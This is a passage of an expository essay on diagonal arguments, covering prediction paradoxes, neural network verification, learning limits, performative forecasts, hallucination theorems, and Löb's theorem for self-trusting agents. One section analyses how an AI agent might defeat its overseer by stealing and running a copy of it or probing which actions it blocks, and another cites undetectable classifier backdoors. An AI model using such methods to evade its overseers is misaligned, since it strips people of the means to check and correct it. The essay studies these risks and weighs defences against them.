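The containment argument makes the same leap, from a different program for each checker to one program that defeats them all.

Scriven might reply that the person could put off her choice until she had finished calculating, however long it took. Lewis and Richardson agreed that nobody could predict such a person, but denied that she was possible. They allowed her time limit to be as high as anyone liked, but she had to have one. If she could have unlimited time, so could the predictor, and then both might calculate forever. Scriven's own third condition also gives her a deadline.

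### A prediction on a slip of paper

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) rejected the idea that the paradox is about speed. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time before the choice. Its opponent reads the slip and chooses the other number. The predictor fails however fast it calculates, and the opponent can be a machine that only swaps 0 and 1.

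They are right about this version, in which the person can read the result of the predictor's calculation instead of repeating it. But this doesn't save Scriven's argument about secret predictions, because Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies if the person has to work out the prediction herself.

Even in the slip-of-paper version, others can still predict the choice. Suppose everyone knows the predictor will write 0 if it can't find a consistent answer. A bystander can then predict that the machine will choose 1. So can the predictor, but it can't write 1 on the slip without changing the machine's choice to 0. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven confused whether the facts determine the choice with whether someone inside the situation can produce a correct prediction without altering the choice.

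### What a diagonal instance needs in practice

A program that is meant to defeat a real checker by a diagonal construction therefore needs several things:

- It must learn the checker's verdict on itself before it acts, either by reading the verdict or by running a copy of the checker.
- If it runs a copy, it needs enough time and memory to finish and still act.
- The people who use the checker must want it to judge programs that consult the checker.

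A company that deploys an AI agent might use another program, an overseer, to decide in advance whether the agent would harm people. The company can keep the overseer's code and verdicts on a separate computer. The agent might still break in and copy them, but whether it could do so depends on the computer's security, which we can't determine with a diagonal argument.

An agent that the company allows to run can infer that the overseer approved it, even without seeing the verdict, but that alone doesn't make it a diagonal instance. If the agent harms people whenever it runs, "harmful" is the right answer, and an accurate overseer can give it. To make that answer wrong, the agent would also have to behave harmlessly after a verdict of "harmful", so it would need to find out the verdict whether or not the overseer approved it.

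The company may prefer an overseer that is smaller and cheaper than the agent, especially if the overseer has to inspect a lot of activity. An agent with enough computing power could then run a copy of the overseer if it obtained one. A larger overseer would be harder to run in secret but would cost the company more. The agent may also be able to get computing power elsewhere, so the company can't rely on the agent's own computer being too small to run the copy unless it also controls what the agent can reach.

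Few useful jobs require an agent to consult a copy of its overseer. An agent that books train tickets doesn't need to, so the company can block it if it tries. The company won't recognize every disguised copy, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for whether a program computes what the overseer computes. But it can still block every agent on which the overseer doesn't reach a verdict.

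The overseer could also make random choices that the agent can't see, such as which tenth of the agent's records to inspect closely. An agent with a copy of the overseer's code could calculate its chance of being caught, but not whether the overseer will inspect a particular record. Randomness doesn't help an overseer that must never be wrong, because Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem also covers checkers that make random choices.

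An overseer may still fail even if no diagonal instance ever appears. An agent may notice which actions the overseer blocks and find harmful ones that it misses, even if the agent has never seen the overseer's code. The overseer may also misunderstand what the agent is doing. Measuring how often these failures happen takes experiments.

### The cost of checking a neural network

For a fixed finite system, the remaining obstacle is the time and memory needed to check it. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no checker for sufficiently expressive systems can be sound, complete and fast at once. A checker may still be fast on many systems and return no answer on the rest. Neural networks, for example, can be very hard to check, but some are manageable.

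Many feed-forward networks use ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. To verify such a network, a checker must show that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding out whether such an input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a positive answer when given the right hint, which here is an input that produces a forbidden output. It is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both.

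A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose we want to give the variables x, y, z and many others the value 0 or 1 so as to satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "x is 1, or y is 0, or z is 1". This is a standard NP-complete puzzle. For each condition, we can add a unit that outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For the condition above, the unit is:

ReLU(y − x − z).

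It outputs 1 when y is 1 and the other two are 0, and outputs 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The network's inputs may also be fractions, so we add a penalty for each variable:

x − 2 × ReLU(x − ½).

Between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only at the two ends. The network adds up these outputs. Its total can be 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a checker that could always tell whether the total stays above 0 could solve every such puzzle. No known method does this quickly in every case. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't settle whether a fast method exists, because it compares programs of the same type with different time limits.

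This proof has no contrarian in it. The network doesn't consult its checker, and hiding the checker's verdict would make the puzzle no easier.

Katz and colleagues also built a verification tool called Reluplex and tested it on networks for an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units. A unit is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs 0, so there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. That is too many to check one by one, but Reluplex proved several safety rules by ruling out large groups of combinations at once. One rule covered how the network scores the advice "no conflict" when another aircraft is distant and much slower.

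Many later tools start by calculating limits on the input to each unit. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x + y + 1) is always on, so the tool can ignore the case in which it is off. If the limits don't settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. A typical result is that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will change the network's label for it. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't cover the next picture or establish that the original label was right.

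Transformers remain largely out of reach for such tools, and harm to people is much harder to define than a changed label.

We can't infer from NP-hardness how long it takes to check a typical trained network. The proof relies only on some networks that encode difficult puzzles, and a network trained to recognize road signs may be nothing like them. Programs that solve the puzzle above often handle industrial problems with millions of variables, yet fail on some carefully constructed ones with a few hundred. Engineers can also train networks so that more of their units stay on, or stay off, throughout the range they want to check, which makes a proof easier to find. They have to test whether this is practical for a given network.

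The worst case matters more if someone chooses the network to defeat the checker. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest developer could add a backdoor to a classifier, so that a secret change to any input would alter its answer. If secure digital signatures exist, someone who can only query the classifier could not find the backdoor in a reasonable time.

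## What diagonal arguments show about prediction and learning

Some diagonal arguments pass all four checks. One proves that no program can learn from experience to predict every sequence that some program could generate.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop a formal logic of induction, with rules for calculating how strongly past observations support a prediction. Putnam, who had objected to Lucas's argument in 1960, published a diagonal argument against Carnap's project in 1963. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, restates it as a conflict between two conditions. Suppose that a method observes a sequence of zeros and ones and, before each new symbol, gives the probability that it will be 1. We might want the following:

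- If a program generates the sequence, the probability that the method gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1.
- The method is itself computable.

No computable prediction method can learn every computable sequence. Given any such method, we can write a program that runs it and always outputs a symbol to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns it.

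Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complex such a sequence has to be. He considered predictors that simply answer 0 or 1, and used this construction:

```
program Opposite():
    start with an empty sequence
    repeat forever:
        run the predictor on the sequence so far
        add the symbol it did not predict
```

Take a predictor that chooses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and chooses 0 if there is a tie.

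| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The majority rule is wrong every time, although the sequence just alternates. A different predictor, which starts with 0 and then always predicts the opposite of the last symbol, gets everything after the first symbol right. This second predictor is wrong every time on 11111…, which the majority rule predicts correctly from the second symbol on. More generally, Legg shows that for every computable sequence there is a predictor that gets it right, so there is no computable sequence that all predictors fail on.

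Legg measures a sequence's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Opposite consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so its sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always answers 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complicated its beginning.

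Legg also connects this result with Gödel's. For every n above some threshold, a sound formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and then run the predictor it found. That program would then learn every sequence up to a complexity far above its own, which is impossible. Legg concludes that incompleteness limits the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. But this unprovable property is extremely demanding, and mathematicians can still prove that a predictor learns some narrower class of sequences.

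### Combining predictors

Making the predictor random doesn't avoid the problem. Legg points out that Opposite can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. A time limit doesn't help either, because reversing a prediction takes very little extra time.

A more promising method, described by Sterkenburg, combines a list of predictors. It gives each one a starting weight, takes the weighted average of their predictions, and increases the weights of those that do well. Suppose the penalty for a prediction is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of one half then gets a penalty of 1 bit. If a predictor on the list starts with weight w, the combination's total penalty exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With a starting weight of 1/1,024, the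 excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

A predictor that combined every computable predictor would do almost as well as any of them on every sequence. But no program can list all the computable predictors, since another program could use the list to construct a computable predictor missing from it. The combined predictor therefore isn't computable.

A computable predictor can compete with every predictor on a shorter list. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs one that competes with all primitive recursive predictors on every sequence. Primitive recursive programs are roughly those of the restricted language described under the first check, where every loop has a length fixed in advance. The new predictor, like the diagonal function g constructed there, cannot be written in that language.

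In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method meant to cover every computable sequence. In its modern form, the method also includes programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list all of these programs, but it can only approximate the resulting predictor's probabilities, without knowing how close it has come, so anyone who uses the method has to stop at some approximation. As Sterkenburg points out, if a program determines when to stop approximating, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it.

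Sterkenburg finds it unhelpful to treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that machine learning is gradually approaching, as some researchers do, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of that ideal. He recommends studying the assumptions built into each learning method and what kinds of data they suit.

A real learner, such as a weather model, therefore has no guarantee of success on every computable sequence. Whether it ever meets a sequence that defeats it depends on where the sequence comes from. An opponent in a game might run a copy of the learner's program and do the opposite of what it predicts, but the weather doesn't.

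### Forecasts that change what they predict

A contrarian who reads a yes-or-no forecast of her own action can always make it false, but she can't always do this to a probability. For example, if she takes an umbrella with probability 1 − p whenever she hears that she will take it with probability p, then a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

| Forecast | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
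| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

The forecast of 0.5 is correct even though she has read it. In Lawvere's terms, replacing p with 1 − p has a fixed point at 0.5, whereas swapping "yes" and "no" has none because it changes both answers.

Economists were debating such forecasts long before the question came up in AI. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true.

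Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of p per cent, some voters turn to the underdog, and the candidate gets 70 − p/5 per cent. A forecast of 60 would be correct if kept private, but publishing it would reduce the result to 58. The newspaper could publish 58⅓ and be correct, because the candidate would then get 58⅓.

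Simon's argument shows that some election forecast will match the result it produces if the result changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100, the curve showing how voters respond runs from the left edge to the right edge. Because the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal on which the forecast equals the result. Votes come in whole numbers, so a real curve would have tiny steps, but if no step is larger than one vote, some forecast is still almost exactly right.

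The argument fails if the curve makes a large jump. For example, if an agent acts whenever the forecast probability is 0.5 or less and not otherwise, the true probability is 1 for those forecasts and 0 for all higher ones, so no forecast matches it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar difficulty in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

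*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their forecasts partly at random. A forecaster publishes a series of forecasts, observes the outcomes and keeps adjusting her forecasting rule. Then, for each new forecast, she picks one of her past rules at random. She doesn't need to know in advance how people respond, as long as the way they respond stays the same. Her error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

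The agent with the jump acts after only one of two nearly identical forecasts, 0.5 and 0.501. The forecaster could toss a coin to choose between them. The agent would then act half the time, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average. But anyone who saw a particular forecast would know what the agent would do next. Perdomo's guarantee allows this because it covers only tests that treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way.

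A correct forecast may also be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Forecasts close to 0.5 are correct on average, but they make the event about as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the forecaster instead announced 0, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time, and the average squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01.

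This creates a problem for anyone who rewards forecasters for accuracy. A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters do best by stating their true probabilities, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the highest-scoring forecast generally doesn't match the resulting probability. For example, if a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, only a forecast of 0.5 matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0 lowers the event's probability to 0.2, so it is inaccurate, but it scores better because its expected squared error is only 0.2.

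### Agents that predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each simulates the other before choosing, neither simulation ever ends. They also can't both predict correctly, because whichever player was going to lose would switch.

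*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

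A contrarian program can query the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. If it answers "yes" with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs that query it and eventually output 0 or 1.

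They also show that agents who use the oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. The players here are ordinary programs within the world they act in, whereas game theory usually treats players as special objects separate from it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a program can approximate a reflective oracle in the limit but cannot compute one. It also proves that a reflective oracle could not solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide too much information. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles for players who must reason about each other's strategies, even in games whose rules they may not know. Such results show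 that agents can model each other without contradiction, but not that real agents have enough computing power to do so. Logical induction, a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, handles self-reference similarly.

### Must language models hallucinate?

Language models sometimes produce plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue by diagonalization that nobody can eliminate these errors.

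The proof treats a language model as a program that answers every question. A "ground truth" is a function that assigns one correct answer to each question. Training supplies questions with their correct answers, and each example produces a new version of the model. The model hallucinates with respect to a ground truth if every version gets at least one question wrong.

Now list the versions as rows and the questions as columns. Here is a small example:

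| | What is 2 + 2? | What is the capital of France? | What colour is a ripe banana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | **4** | Paris | yellow |
| Version 2 | 4 | **Paris** | green |
| Version 3 | 5 | Rome | **yellow** |
| Constructed ground truth | 5 | Rome | green |

The constructed ground truth differs from the nth version's answer to the nth question, so every version is wrong at least once. To make each version wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to the nth question differ from the answers of all of the first n versions. Version 3, for example, is then wrong about the third question and every later one. The construction works for any collection of models that a computer can list, and therefore for any single model.

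The table also shows why the theorem shouldn't be applied directly to real models. Version 1 answers all three questions correctly by ordinary standards, and counts as hallucinating only because the proof defines the correct answer to 2 + 2 as 5. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. But the theorem's ground truth is constructed to make each model wrong, whereas the facts about France don't depend on what a model answers. For any computable ground truth, some program gets every answer right.

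Xu and colleagues do prove a version of Putnam's and Legg's result: no training method that learns only from examples produces a perfect model for every possible ground truth. They also recognize that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering questions outside its training data, but one that answers even one such question will be wrong for some ground truth. They note that the theorem about arbitrary models doesn't apply to models that get information from search engines or databases as well as from training examples, and that the proof doesn't show how likely errors are.

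In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single ground truth on which every language model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this ground truth. But they also prove that, for any ground truth and any fixed distribution of questions, enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as we like.

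Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions may have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a person asks a question it gets wrong is less than one in a million.

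The positive proof uses a model that memorizes its training data and returns an empty answer to any other question. There are only finitely many questions up to a given length, and we can choose a length that people's questions rarely exceed. With enough examples, the model will almost certainly have memorized the answers to nearly all the questions within that length that people are likely to ask. The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it doesn't cover someone who deliberately looks for questions the model gets wrong.

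Memorization could require an enormous amount of data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten fragments. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the ground truth or the questions. They don't suggest training models by memorization. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They are right to rule out the diagonal argument, but their theorem doesn't show that anyone can obtain enough data to make errors rare.

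Some later authors still draw the stronger conclusion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal construction and describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". Errors can be infinite in number without being pervasive, as the example with 20 questions shows.

Other recent work explains hallucination without diagonalization. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal components as bidders competing to influence its answer. If all the components compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: reporting their knowledge truthfully, adding no unsupported confidence, keeping every relevant component involved, and giving the best available answer. Karpowicz stresses that this does not prove that every model or every query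 must fail. An overconfident answer may also be true.

Statistical results are more useful than the diagonal theorem for estimating how often models will be wrong, because the diagonal theorem gives no error rate. Karpowicz cites a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies in their data. Such a model must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the proportion of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the facts of some type appeared only once, for example, the theorem implies an error rate of at least about a fifth for facts of that type.

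## What diagonal arguments show about agents that trust their own reasoning

An agent that plans ahead relies on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. When it puts off a problem until tomorrow or designs a successor, it assumes that the answers reached later will be worth having. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits how far an agent can prove such assumptions. Chalmers adapted it to criticize Penrose's certainty about his own soundness, but the theorem also applies to machines that reason about themselves.

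### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic, and write Prov(S) for "F proves S". Anyone who believes that F is sound accepts the following for every statement S:

If F proves S, then S is true.

We write "if F proves S, then S is true" as Prov(S) → S. Löb's theorem states that F proves Prov(S) → S only if F already proves S. For example, unless F proves Goldbach's conjecture, F can't prove that a proof of the conjecture in F would be correct.

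The argument starts with the diagonal lemma, which provides a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "if F proves L, then S". Now suppose that F proves Prov(S) → S. Then F also proves each of these:

1. If F proves L, then F proves "if F proves L, then S". (The two are equivalent.)
2. If F proves L, then F proves that F proves L. (Checking a proof is a calculation.)
3. If F proves L, then F proves S. (This combines steps 1 and 2.)
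4. If F proves L, then S. (This combines step 3 with the supposition.)
5. L. (Step 4 is equivalent to L.)
6. F proves L. (Step 5 completed a proof of L, and F can verify it.)
7. S. (This combines steps 4 and 6.)

Gödel's second theorem follows if we take S to be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that F does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F proves this only if F proves 0 = 1, so a consistent F can't prove its own consistency.

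Löb's theorem also implies that F proves any sentence H that asserts its own provability in F, the reverse of a Gödel sentence. F proves that H is equivalent to Prov(H), so it proves Prov(H) → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H.

### A parent and its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to an AI that builds its own replacement. They refined the work with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors much like itself, which approve similar successors in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

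In their example, a parent acts only if it has a proof in F that the action will either achieve its goal or change nothing that matters. Call such an action safe. The parent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system F. Building it is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that this is safe. The obvious argument is:

- The successor takes an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
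- If F proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
- Every action the successor takes is therefore safe.

The parent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's code. The second premise is Löb's formula, with "this action is safe" as S. If F proved this formula for every possible action, then by Löb's theorem F would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. The parent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor with exactly the same standards, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

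The same problem arises if the parent builds nothing but wants to establish today that it will be right to act on the proofs it finds tomorrow.

If the successor shows the parent a proof that opening a valve is safe, the parent can check the proof and reach the same conclusion, as in proof-carrying code. But the parent then has to stay in charge and check every proof, which it can't do if the successor has replaced it. The parent could instead work out in advance everything the successor will do, but then a more capable successor would be of little use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve the successor without predicting its particular choices, a condition they called the Vingean principle.

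The parent knows exactly which rule its successor follows and lacks only a proof that following the rule leads to safe actions. This obstacle differs from the one in the undecidability claims about self-modifying programs, which concern programs in general.

### Chains of trust

Every action becomes acceptable, however dangerous, if we try to repair the rule by loosening it to count an action as acceptable when it is safe or when F proves that it is acceptable. For any action, F proves "if F proves that this action is acceptable, then it is acceptable", because that is part of the rule. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves that the action is acceptable.

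A sounder repair gives the parent a stronger system than its successor's. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S" for every statement S. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way.

Each successor can also prove less than its parent. For example, T₁ proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but T₀ doesn't. Starting with a stronger system doesn't prevent the chain from ending. We can construct a system that trusts every Tₙ, but its successor has to use a particular one, such as T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and the chain then has a million steps left. Logicians can continue the construction far beyond this, but every descending chain still ends after finitely many steps.

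An ascending chain, in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever, also fails, even though no system is assumed to trust itself. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by 1 gives a T₁ proof, so T₀ can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ proves. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to block this shift. Each system Tₙ trusts the next only on the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in a much stronger system, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If the set theory is consistent, Tₙ can confirm the condition for any particular n by calculation, but it can't prove the condition for all n at once, which the shift would require. The resulting systems are consistent, and every agent can approve a successor as strong as itself. However, T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the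 condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that the set theory is inconsistent. If the set theory is consistent, an agent that reasons in T₀ therefore accepts a false mathematical statement.

Their other construction adds a symbol *k* for a whole number whose value the system can't determine. If *k* is positive, the agent may trust any statement its own system proves, but only after replacing *k* with *k* − 1 in that statement. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent can conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1 steps. The system is consistent however large *k* is, so from outside we can choose a number that will never run out in practice. But it is unclear what *k* would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. The index *Tiling Agents*, on the discussion site LessWrong, lists later proposals, including a 2014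 transfinite version of this method and a 2015 logic that tolerates contradictions.

Artemov's method of proving consistency one derivation at a time doesn't remove the obstacle either, because an agent using it would still have to infer truth from provability to reach a general conclusion.

### Agents with limited proofs

Real agents can only search for proofs of limited length, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent F from proving "if S has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then S" for a single statement S. There are finitely many texts that short. If one of them is a proof of S, then F proves S, and if none is, F can prove that by checking them all. But with 100 different characters there are about 10^2000 texts to check, and a separate check for every limit would never give the agent a general reason to trust itself.

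Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that a general reason of this kind runs into Löb's theorem again. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose that F proves the following with a single proof that covers every k:

If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then F also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow with k, but it can grow very slowly. If the system encodes proofs efficiently, it only has to grow faster than any fixed multiple of the number of digits in k. So if p(k) means "plan number k is safe", an agent that could prove in general that its short safety proofs are right could also prove that every plan above the threshold is safe.

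The same theorem has a useful consequence in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Critch's version, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player is a program that can read the other's code:

```
program FairBot(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one proves that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
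        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that both searches will fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. F can prove this implication for every k from FairBot's code alone, and the bounded theorem then gives a proof of p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

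FairBot resembles the sentence H that asserts its own provability, whereas a contrarian resembles the Gödel sentence. FairBot can't be exploited, because a sound system can't prove that a defector will cooperate. Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so changing a comment in the code could make them defect. Critch's full theorem covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

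*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes logics of belief that avoid the obstacle. It points out that the logic behind Critch's result stays consistent because it lacks the axiom that whatever is provable is true. Whether agents based on the new logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still an open question.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

All these remedies require proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it day by day, while a separate program slowly publishes theorems. For example, if there is no quick way to calculate some distant digit of π, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is 7.

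The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. If a statement and its negation cost 45 cents each, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement means. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of prices a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses and using a strategy that a computer can generate quickly.

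To set each day's prices, the algorithm simulates traders and searches for prices at which their combined strategy can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader could buy whenever a price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, there might be no such price, just as no forecast is correct for an agent whose behaviour changes abruptly when the forecast reaches one half.

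The table shows how a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic treats some statements about itself and about consistency, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In the first row, f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

| Statement on day n | Probability as n grows |
|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols | approaches 1 |
| Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of any length | approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1 |
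| the nth system on an easily generated list of inconsistent systems is consistent | approaches 0 |
| the inductor's probability for this sentence today is below 0.8 | approaches 0.8 |

The third row is harder to achieve than it looks. A program that trusted every system until someone found a contradiction would be wrong about some of them for a very long time, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be extremely long. The inductor learns the pattern much earlier. The contrarian sentence in the last row is true if its price is clearly below 80 cents, so traders buy it, and false if the price is clearly above, so they sell. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

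A logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Its probability for a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give on a later day. Its probability for a statement, given that it will later assign the statement a probability above 95 per cent, is at least about 95 per cent, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. This is close to what the parent wanted to prove about its successor.

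Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof needs implications that hold exactly, while the inductor's trust has a margin of error that shrinks over time. The inductor also doesn't trust itself about everything. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if the inductor will give it a probability below 50 per cent next month. If the inductor learned that this probability would be exactly 50 per cent, it should conclude that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorem with a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one to allow for such cases.

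### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and no computable formula gives the day by which its probabilities will be good. They also show that the sequence would still count as a logical inductor if all its probabilities on day 23 were replaced with zeros. The guarantees are about the long run, so an engineer who has to decide on day 23 whether to install a successor can't rely on them.

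The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, and someone who needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to work on that question. It doesn't choose actions either. An agent whose program will in fact choose action A has to consider what would happen if the same program chose B, even though it is mathematically impossible for that program to choose B. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor gives sensible answers to such questions. Finally, a logical inductor trusts the later probabilities of the same algorithm, whereas an agent's successor might have a new design or different goals.

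In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn from beliefs to decisions and look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't want to modify itself. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can want to change itself even if it has no doubts about its logic. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives it $100 if it would have paid on heads. Judged before the toss, an agent that would pay gains $45 on average. An agent that considers only its situation after heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to turn itself into one that pays.

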